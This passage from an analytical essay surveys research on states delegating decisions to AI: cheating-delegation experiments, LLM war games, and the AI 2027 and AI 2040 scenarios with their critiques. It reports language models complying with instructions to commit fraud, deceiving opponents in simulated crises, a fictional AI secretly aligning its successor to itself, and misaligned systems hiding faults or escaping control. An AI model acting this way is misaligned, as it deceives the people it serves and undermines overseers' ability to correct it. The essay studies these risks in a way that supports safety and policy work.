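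The samples are small. The delegating groups together succeeded 20 times out of 23. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in six.

The improvement also disappeared in mixed groups. When three people played alongside three programs taken from successful groups, 11 of 16 groups reached the target, about the same share as in all-human groups. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more. A government that kept its human decision-makers might similarly blame a rival's AI for a breakdown the AI hadn't caused.

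Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, had groups play a collective-risk dilemma twice and let them reprogram their delegates in between. People who delegated contributed more when their choices were limited, but they weren't more successful. Some groups narrowly missed the target because of small errors in their programs, which nobody could correct during the game. Two states that delegate to bind themselves would face the same problem, since being able to reverse the delegation quickly would help them correct errors but would weaken the commitment.

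It is also unclear how much these results depend on machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that in related work by de Melo, people behaved just as fairly when they wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation as when they programmed a machine to act for them. If deciding in advance is what makes people fairer, a government could get the same benefit by writing careful standing orders for human officers, as Eisenhower did.

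### When people only state a goal

Delegation had much worse effects in Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, while claiming a six every time earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

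| Method | What the participant specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Each report | 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method was available, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

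The researchers attribute this to how wrong it feels to cheat under each method. Someone writing rules has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a two, which feels much like lying in person. Turning a dial towards profit doesn't require any mention of a lie, because the program works out how to make the money.

This may also be why delegation improved behaviour in the cooperation experiments. Participants there mostly had to specify what the machine would do, such as how much it would contribute each round, so they couldn't avoid stating a selfish choice by giving it only a goal. They also chose before they were tempted. But the comparison is imperfect, because a selfish choice in the cooperation games hurt other players, while a false die roll cost only the researchers. People were also less honest when they wrote rules for the machine than when they reported die rolls themselves,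 which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

If a government tells an AI system only to secure a border, the minister who gave the order can later deny having wanted the methods the system used. An agreement on the terms for handing decisions to AI would probably prevent more abuse if it required explicit rules about what a system may do. However, states delegate to capable systems partly because these systems find methods their owners wouldn't have thought of, so a state that feared falling behind would resist such a requirement.

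Köbis and colleagues also studied whether agents would obey instructions to cheat. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and 975 others acted as the human agents. People didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines complied much more often. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the die game and a similar experiment on tax evasion, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

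The researchers then tried adding warnings. Three of the four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, still usually cheated in the die game after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. If they don't, an AI meant to disobey orders that breach a treaty may need a specific ban on each kind of breach.

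These results are some evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI administrators would be less likely than human officials to refuse an order on principle, at least when the order is to commit petty fraud.

### Hidden delegation

People may also behave differently if they know that the other side has delegated its decisions to AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* studied this in standard economic games and found adverse reactions among people who knew they were dealing with a language model. Those who didn't know whether they faced a person or the model earned about as much as those who knew they faced a person (0.71 and 0.69 on an index of payoffs). When participants could hide the delegation, they gave the model an average of 41% of their decisions.

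This gives a state a reason to hide its delegation even if it is keeping an agreement. Inspection would reveal which decisions its AI makes, and the rival might trust those decisions less. It is hard to tell from the experiment how strong this effect would be between governments, which already distrust each other and have much more to lose from being deceived.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite good reason to doubt it. It is one of the main ways human control becomes nominal. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement.

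Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied aversion to AI and automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much, in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

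If the same holds for officers, a short course on AI could do harm by turning distrust into overconfidence. An agreement that requires a human veto would then also need to set training requirements for whoever holds it. But the participants were ordinary adults doing a brief task. An officer has more training and more at stake, but also far less freedom to ignore a warning. A single session also can't show what happens after months of approving recommendations that are nearly always right, the situation that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

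States may sometimes want to weaken human control to make their threats more credible. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have been more credible because humans had less control over them. A state that visibly delegates is like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws out the steering wheel. The first state to do so gains an advantage unrelated to speed, which both states would have to give up under an agreement that kept humans in charge.

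### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can test more directly how AI systems would handle military decisions by having them make such decisions in a simulation. Rivera and colleagues (2024) did this with five language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight imaginary countries and chose from actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their weapons, which led to more conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

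Payne used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. One of the superpowers had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader more willing to take risks. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
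2. It predicted the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in the prediction.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which didn't have to match.
4. The two actions took effect at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew that it was an accident.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides found each other's threats highly credible. Payne found no sign of a nuclear taboo, which is the reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all that many scholars attribute to human leaders. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare,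 however.

The models also deceived each other without being told to, announcing peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Such a lie would have been harder to hide in the experiments where programs could read each other's code. Payne's models could judge each other only by their words and past behaviour, much like two governments whose AI systems can't inspect each other.

Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. Each model played only 12 games against the other two, so the exact rates mean little, but the reversal is hard to dismiss. It suggests that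 a system could pass a test in a slow-moving crisis and behave differently when it believes its side is running out of time. Military planners who expected an intelligence explosion would be under similar time pressure, as would two states approaching an agreed date for a handoff.

Some of the aggression may come from the rules. Every game had a winner, and if neither side had knocked the other out, the final balance between them decided the result. A real government can consider a crisis a success even if nobody wins. Payne's study also has no human players for comparison, and he argues that researchers should check such simulations against what is known about human reasoning before drawing lessons from them.

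Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. This is better evidence that current models shouldn't simply replace experts, but both the experts and the models were playing a game. The experts knew that nobody would die, and they might have been more cautious or more frightened in a real crisis.

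*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that proposals to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. It reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in experiments that used the design of an earlier war game.

The finding seems to weaken the claim that language models are aggressive by nature, but it makes verification harder. If a small change in instructions can make a model less aggressive, another can presumably reverse the effect. Two states could agree to use a model that had passed every test, and either could later alter its behaviour without changing the model itself. Tests before a handoff would have to cover the instructions and the setting as well as the model, and somebody would have to check that all three stayed the same.

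### Playing out an AI race

In role-play exercises, human players make the decisions. They represent governments or companies, and organisers decide how the world responds. These are the only experiments in which anyone has tried to negotiate a deal about advanced AI, though they are experiments only in a loose sense, because the organisers rarely change one condition at a time.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play states such as the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the direction of the race.

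These recurring themes don't give a reliable rate at which agreements form or fail, because facilitators write the crises and remember striking games better than dull ones. The themes do fit the theory fairly well. In the repeated game, an agreement fails if a state can gain by cheating before the other side can respond, and a state that steals a rival's model may catch up at once. A crisis can quickly change the value of waiting for both sides.

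RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the series' first year, with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders among the players. Each run lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

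In each exercise, the players face a crisis for American security or the economy that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a report from the same series, describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players formed a committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, and recommended how the government should respond.

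Everyone in such a committee plays the American side, so nobody can accept or reject an offer on China's behalf. The format can show whether American officials would think of proposing a deal and what they would want from it, but not how often the two countries would agree. It may be a good way to study how a race leads governments to hand decisions to AI, because a government that does this out of fear acts on its own guess about its rival.

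The AI Futures Project's tabletop games include rival governments, and a player who took part in two of them described very different endings. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the remaining players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

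The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. In the first game, if talks failed, the United States could probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the risk. There was also little time, because that game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have pressed harder for a deal early on, so another group of players might have done better.

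Two other events in the Chinese game matter for the terms of an agreement. American companies failed to detect a power-seeking AI because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, and this AI sought power within some ethical limits. It would have qualified for a handoff under an agreement that only required passing such tests. Non-nuclear missiles also destroyed many data centres. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of the world's remaining compute. This complicates mutually assured compute destruction, since carrying out the threat could start a fight over whoever makes replacement chips.

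The contrast between the two games is suggestive, but there were only two. The AI Futures Project has proposed a deal of this kind, and the organisers choose how likely the AIs are to be misaligned and how much time is left. The successful game also assumed that the leading state wants an agreement, which is the most doubtful condition. Its result is therefore better evidence about what a willing American government could achieve than about whether the United States and China will agree.

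### What carries over to states

Automation bias probably carries over best to government, since officers and ministers are also individuals reading a machine's advice. The effect of vague goals could be stronger there, because officials often have reasons to want deniability. But unlike online participants, they also face lawyers, records and colleagues. The results of the simulated crises apply only to states that use similar models with similar instructions, and developers replace models much faster than governments negotiate treaties.

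The cooperation experiments don't include a race to delegate. In the common-pot game, everyone who delegated did so before the first round, and nobody gained power over the others by delegating sooner. A player who distrusted the group could contribute less but couldn't overtake it. The experiments are therefore more relevant to how two states might behave once both have delegated than to whether they could both hold off on delegating.

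None of these studies directly compared delegation that the parties had agreed on with delegation they had not. In the laboratory experiments, either the researchers imposed delegation or each person chose it alone, and the results were compared with those of people who acted for themselves. The closest comparison was between groups in which everyone used a program and groups in which only half the members were programs, but the players had not negotiated either arrangement. In one of the two AI Futures games an agreement succeeded, and in the other an attempt at one failed. However, the games also differed in which government was worried and competent, and the agreement was about pausing AI development. No one in either game negotiated which decisions to hand to AI or how to take them back.

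## Written scenarios and proposals: AI 2027, AI 2040 and their critics

The AI Futures Project has published a year-by-year scenario for each route. *AI 2027* follows a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group released in July 2026, follows a deal between the two countries that delays superintelligence by a decade and ends with a partial handoff to AI.

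The writers of a scenario like this choose its events and dates. A scenario can show that a series of events is consistent. It can also expose gaps, because a writer describing 2033 has to decide who is allowed to switch off whose computers. It can't show that the events are likely, and each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, so readers can compare its early years with what happened. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that events were going roughly as he had expected, although AI systems were behaving somewhat worse and governments somewhat better. This is some evidence that the group judges the near future well, but only weak evidence for the scenario's endings, which depend on systems nobody has built.

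*AI 2040* is a recommendation. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to both scenarios, America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as the writers think they would, including by cheating. The story therefore can't show that an American government would want the deal. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi reports that Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo answers that, apart from a few grey areas, everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them.

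### How the handoff happens in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has enough access by September 2027, before the story splits into two endings, that its company is trusting it not to take control. In the race ending, in which everyone dies, the company presses on and Agent-4 builds its successor. A reader commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recalls that Agent-4 took two months, from October to December 2027, to produce an Agent-5 aligned to Agent-4 itself. Kokotajlo's test for who makes a decision is whose preferences best predict it. By that test, AI took over the choice of what the next system would want during those two months.

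In the slowdown ending, people carry out what thezvi calls a hard reset at a crucial moment. They later rely on a superintelligence that does obey them, and decisions pass to it less visibly. By July 2028, it is negotiating the treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee that has the power to object has stopped doing so. Humanity survives, but 80,000 Hours sums up this ending as an irreversible concentration of power and the other as extinction.

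Rivalry contributes mainly by limiting how cautious anyone can be. Kokotajlo describes a race in which companies let AIs run research and the government puts AIs in charge of military tasks, because each side assumes that the other will do the same. Regulation is still possible, but it can't cause a delay longer than the United States' lead of a few months. In one of the group's role-plays, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the players in charge of the companies told them to go faster.

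The slowdown ending has the same rival, so rivalry alone doesn't determine the outcome. But it does affect the order of events, since the two countries reach their treaty only after AI systems are making the decisions.

### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040* begins much like *AI 2027*. AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the new president can choose among five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
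|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down on terms that both countries can verify | Yes |
| B | Uses up its lead on safety and may sabotage Chinese AI to gain time | No |
| C | Uses up its lead on safety | No |
| D | Races as fast as it can | No |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI | Yes |

The scenario includes short versions of the plans without a deal. In these, the United States and China negotiate, but the United States won't let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable.

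Plan A has five stages:

1. In 2029, both countries declare where their AI chips are and stop all new training for about six months. Meanwhile, they refit existing data centres so that these can serve customers but can't train new models.
2. In the early 2030s, companies start training again in data centres that both countries monitor. A ceiling limits how capable AI may become, and both countries raise it at the same rate and at the same time. Companies publish their research, but not the trained models themselves.
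3. In the mid-2030s, both countries stop at about the level of the best human experts.
4. Billions of these systems then work on alignment, while people keep them confined.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer".

There is no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing. If a country dislikes what it sees, it complains, bargains or threatens.

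The long pause relies on control, meaning measures that stop a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Data centres have such slow outgoing connections that copying a model over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and researchers create misaligned systems to test whether they could escape. If these measures work, people can get a lot of work from AI under Plan A without a trust handoff. The AI Futures Project itself expects most powerful actors to hand off trust too early, so Plan A requires governments to avoid a mistake that the project thinks they would normally make.

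The sovereignty layer covers powers that could end the arrangement or the world, such as nuclear weapons, the example Astral Codex Ten gives. The American president and the Chinese leader still run their countries from day to day, but if somebody attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles for no reason, an aligned AI refuses. The reasoning is that people cause nuclear war, cheating and the collapse of the deal, so reliable AIs should have the final say over them.

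This reverses the usual veto, which lets a human block a machine. It also makes it doubtful that humans could take the power back. Until 2040 the countries can undo much of what they have built, but an AI that can refuse an order to launch can presumably also refuse an order to give up that power. The plan describes the pace of the handoff and the systems involved in some detail, but is vaguer about what evidence would make people confident enough to go ahead. The best case is a new kind of AI that researchers can prove things about mathematically.

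Human control of the policy layer could also become nominal. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and voters, politicians and journalists rely on AI forecasters that recommend policies and argue convincingly that they will work. Their position is close to that of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. One difference is that many competing AIs advise the public, and their training is open to inspection, so a voter who distrusts one can consult another.

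### Why not faster, and why not wait

The authors oppose rushing mainly because alignment failures can stay hidden. A capable system that realises it is misaligned may hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply find and fix each fault. Kokotajlo expects to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. Safe methods may also take more time or computing power than unsafe ones. He thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions, and he finds it absurd to expect a solution in three months.

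Their case against waiting indefinitely rests mostly on how long the deal can last. Arms control agreements tend to end, as New START did in 2026, and Astral Codex Ten adds that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the countries don't use the time the deal gives them, they end up back in the race. Chips and algorithms also improve, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors can't find every project. Astral Codex Ten also argues, as the main scenario does not, that the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might prevent add up over the decades.

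Another risk is a hidden project. The authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive lead. This is roughly consistent with their estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would run about 19 times slower, so an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about 19 years.

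These reasons conflict with another part of the plan, which allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. During a long pause, any hidden project would keep advancing and the treaty would weaken with age. The governments would eventually have to choose between handing decisions to systems they don't fully trust and waiting longer. They would feel much the same pressure as in a race, even if both sides had kept every promise.

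### The odds of a deal

The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports 3–15% for Plan A and 25–50% for an all-out race, which the authors consider the most likely path. The 80,000 Hours range may be higher because it includes similar deals. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

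He tentatively thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. Americans may take the loss of control more seriously, but their country is ahead. China's leaders probably think time is on their side, but he expects them to become interested if they realise they can't catch up before superintelligence arrives.

The group has run about 100 role-plays, most of which start a few months before companies automate AI research. In quite a few, players representing the United States and China agree to shut down AI, but usually after a system has escaped. Three or four ended with most of the world's data centres switched off, a rogue AI hiding on scattered laptops and at least one government running a secret project.

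About ten games began with both governments already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two, the countries limited computing power without requiring companies to open their research. They made little progress on alignment, a new American administration ended the restraint, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

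Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to follow. Ngo had argued that the original framing concedes too much, since many Americans want regulation whatever China does. Kokotajlo also thinks an American slowdown would slow China, because Chinese developers copy much of their progress from American ones. If he is right, the United States could take the first steps before it trusts China or signs a treaty with it. The project published proposals for domestic regulation in August.

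### Destroying the computers if the deal fails

Countries that pause near the threshold of superintelligence but keep building data centres could race much faster if the deal collapsed. The proposed safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), which covers the data centres that countries build after signing and is meant to return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal.

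The proposal would do this in two ways at once. Chips in American data centres would need a regular coded message from China to keep working, and vice versa. In case somebody got around the codes, each country would also put its data centres within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each side could send troops to seize the other's data centres. The operators would presumably destroy their own chips to prevent their capture, which is less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on data centres in Virginia.

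Kokotajlo wants the destruction to cost a large part of the economy, so that governments will consider it only when a rival is doing something that frightens them more than that loss. If the loss were small, they would threaten it in disputes over tariffs.

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes the most detailed objection to this arrangement in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which compares the new data centres to flammable structures that a city builds to study an approaching fire. The deal holds back software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson calculates what would happen if the deal broke down and the data centres survived, using the plan authors' estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster.

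| | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power compared with the start | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Speed of an intelligence explosion | 5² = 25 times | 5⁴ = 625, or about 600 times |
| Length, if it would have taken a year | About two weeks | About a day or less |

Software adds to the problem because companies must publish algorithms that are too dangerous to use, and a cheater could adopt all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have the means to cheat. Each might fear that another could reach superintelligence within a week, which gives it a reason to go first. In the repeated game, an agreement lasted only if the other side could respond before a lead became permanent, and here the time to respond shrinks every year.

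How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But Davidson points out that on the default path, a shortage of computing power might prevent an explosion. If the risk of extinction on that path is 10%, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

The fivefold estimate is probably the main crux, and lowering it would not solve the problem. A lower estimate makes the deal's own data centres much less dangerous if the deal fails, but it also makes secret projects a greater threat. If ten times as much computing power only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would be 16 times faster instead of 600, but the hidden project with 1.5% of the computing power would need only about three and a half years instead of 19.

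#### Whether anyone would do it

MACD is supposed to make this danger irrelevant. Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect a breach within days, especially if the cheater could set millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. He also doubts that the other side could act quickly enough, because the cheater might already have disabled the shutdown codes, prepared troops to defend its data centres and copied its best models elsewhere. If the cheater were a third power such as Europe, China could reach some of its data centres and America could reach others, so each would have to rely on the other to act.

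His greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to punish a cheater at all. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops a state from attacking, but under MACD it could stop a state from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or do nothing and keep them. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

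China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Both countries also store older chips that MACD doesn't threaten, and the United States has ten times as many. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the threat could weaken. Suppose that destroying the data centres would do a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe. A state should then destroy them only if it thinks the cheater's project is more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe. If the cheater has copied its models elsewhere, so that destruction prevents the catastrophe only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%. The harm from destroying the data centres grows as the economy comes to depend on AI, and the apparent danger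 of the project falls as alignment research progresses. Unless the danger of a faster intelligence explosion outweighs both effects, the threat is least credible late in the decade.

As a tentative fix, Davidson suggests that countries program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This might make the threat credible, but it resembles an automatic version of Perimeter. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could destroy most of the world economy, with nobody in Petrov's position to doubt it. The scheme would also hand a large decision to AI, possibly years before the date Plan A sets for such a handoff.

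#### Limiting hardware first

Davidson would rather begin by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A breakdown of the agreement would then be less explosive, because countries would need time to build computers. If the ban worked badly, they could allow more hardware later, whereas a country that had already built the hardware would be very reluctant to demolish it.

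One drawback is that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't read. Another is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson would reduce leaks with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large or specialised computers. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

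Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version like this. He preferred hardware because a country can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new designs cause more misalignment than larger versions of existing ones, and a safe method might need ten times as much computing power. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy limits of this kind could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

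He mostly concedes the risk that governments won't act. He imagines American companies announcing that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, so they let it happen and hope. He still thinks this is much better than the present course, because researchers would have had years to examine the evidence and the remaining risk would seem fairly low. But this reply works only if governments judge the risk correctly, and the authors consider a mistake by regulators the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

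### Who gains, and who decides

Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China, which could use the published algorithms and would gain a larger share of computing power. If the deal then failed and nobody carried out MACD, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. He thinks a Chinese win would probably lead to a single global dictator. MACD would restore the American advantage in computing power, but China would keep what it had learned. He adds that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this risk.

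Kokotajlo replies that the United States stays ahead in computing power throughout, and that China is probably already getting American algorithms through spying. Both men can be right about computing power, because America keeps its lead but the lead shrinks from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one in 2040. American officials who care about the size of the lead could reject such a deal even if nobody cheated.

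Inspectors can verify whether each country is below the ceiling, but they can't settle how high it should be or how the gains should be shared. Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in economic size. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, America's would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. The scenario therefore limits growth to one doubling a year, but the countries would have to negotiate that limit too.

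*Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that it is only half a deal. The plan explains at length how governments would see all the computing power and be able to destroy it, but has no procedures for making decisions. The AI Futures Project left these out partly on purpose. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were constantly in touch despite spying on each other. He expects hundreds of officials to bargain case by case, and hopes that formal procedures will develop later. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking them, which rivals who disagree about whether AI is dangerous don't yet have.

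Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and power, and would also demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. He objects to treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Kokotajlo says that other countries could host the buildings, and that some would welcome the money and influence. Using other hosts would settle where to put the buildings, but it would also give more governments the power to destroy them.

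A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* argues that officials can explain away even clear evidence of danger, and wants a standard of conduct for them. The slow American response to Russia's breach of the INF Treaty illustrates the risk. Officials judging an AI system would be more tempted to dismiss the evidence, because approval would bring growth and refusal would anger powerful companies.

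The plan's main remedy is to make research public as it happens. A government inspector who visits once a month can miss things or believe a false explanation. If everyone can see the work, a rival company has a reason to point out the danger, and the regulator hears from both sides, as a judge does. This should make honest mistakes less common, but it doesn't force an official to act. Kokotajlo thinks full openness is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. He says anyone who is really afraid of regulators' mistakes should favour a complete shutdown.

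### Sabotage without an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and argue that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

MAIM and MACD both threaten AI projects, but only MACD has both sides' consent. Under MACD, each side deliberately makes its data centres easy for the other to destroy, and inspectors report what happens inside them. Under MAIM, states have to rely on their spies, guess when a project has become intolerable, and attack property on the rival's soil, so a wrong guess is more likely to lead to war. But a state that covertly sabotages a rival doesn't automatically lose its own data centres, so it may find a small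 attack easier to order than the destruction that MACD requires.

MAIM leaves a large gap on decisions about handoff. It is meant to stop an attempt at dominance, which takes a huge and fairly visible project. It would do little about an army that gradually lets ordinary AI systems choose its targets, and it doesn't require anyone to test those systems or keep the ability to return the decisions to people. Even if states prevented each other from achieving dominance, they could still be afraid enough to delegate decisions to AI.

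The threat of sabotage could also help bring about an agreement. A leader who expects sabotage has less to gain by racing, so a verified slowdown becomes more attractive. But the threat could convince the other side to hide its projects, which would make verification harder.

### A long halt

Plan S would shut down the development of more advanced AI and postpone the handoff, perhaps for decades. MIRI, a research institute that advocates a halt, has drafted an international agreement. Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right conclusion is probably that nothing like present methods is safe enough for superintelligence, but expects people to push on instead of accepting it. Still, an attempt at Plan A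 might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

In a reply to a comment on its announcement, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better. Kokotajlo's main objection is that it probably wouldn't last. He might switch to it if he became convinced that countries could keep a stable deal for decades. He also argues that countries that stop completely can't stay ahead of a hidden project and would lose most of the benefits of AI.

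Supporters and critics also disagree about what people would do with the extra time. One commenter suggested raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide later whether to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo's group thought it was almost impossible to do this for most of the population within 30 years. A halt might still help by giving researchers more time to work and the public more time to think.

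Another commenter said that both plans would fail if somebody found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted strict limits on sharing AI research, enforced by Chinese and American officials working inside each other's laboratories. A reply pointed out that both governments would then learn of such a discovery, and either could use it in secret. Publishing all AI research spreads dangerous ideas more widely, but it also lets more people notice when somebody uses them.

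If AI development stopped, governments could still hand more and more decisions to the systems they already had. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change society about as much as the internet did over 20 years. Plan S would therefore need its own rules about handoff, at least for military decisions, although weaker systems would be less able to exploit any trust placed in them.

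### One shared mistake

If both countries in a coordinated handoff use the same tests and the same theory of alignment, a single error could affect all their systems at once. Separate handoffs may avoid this danger.

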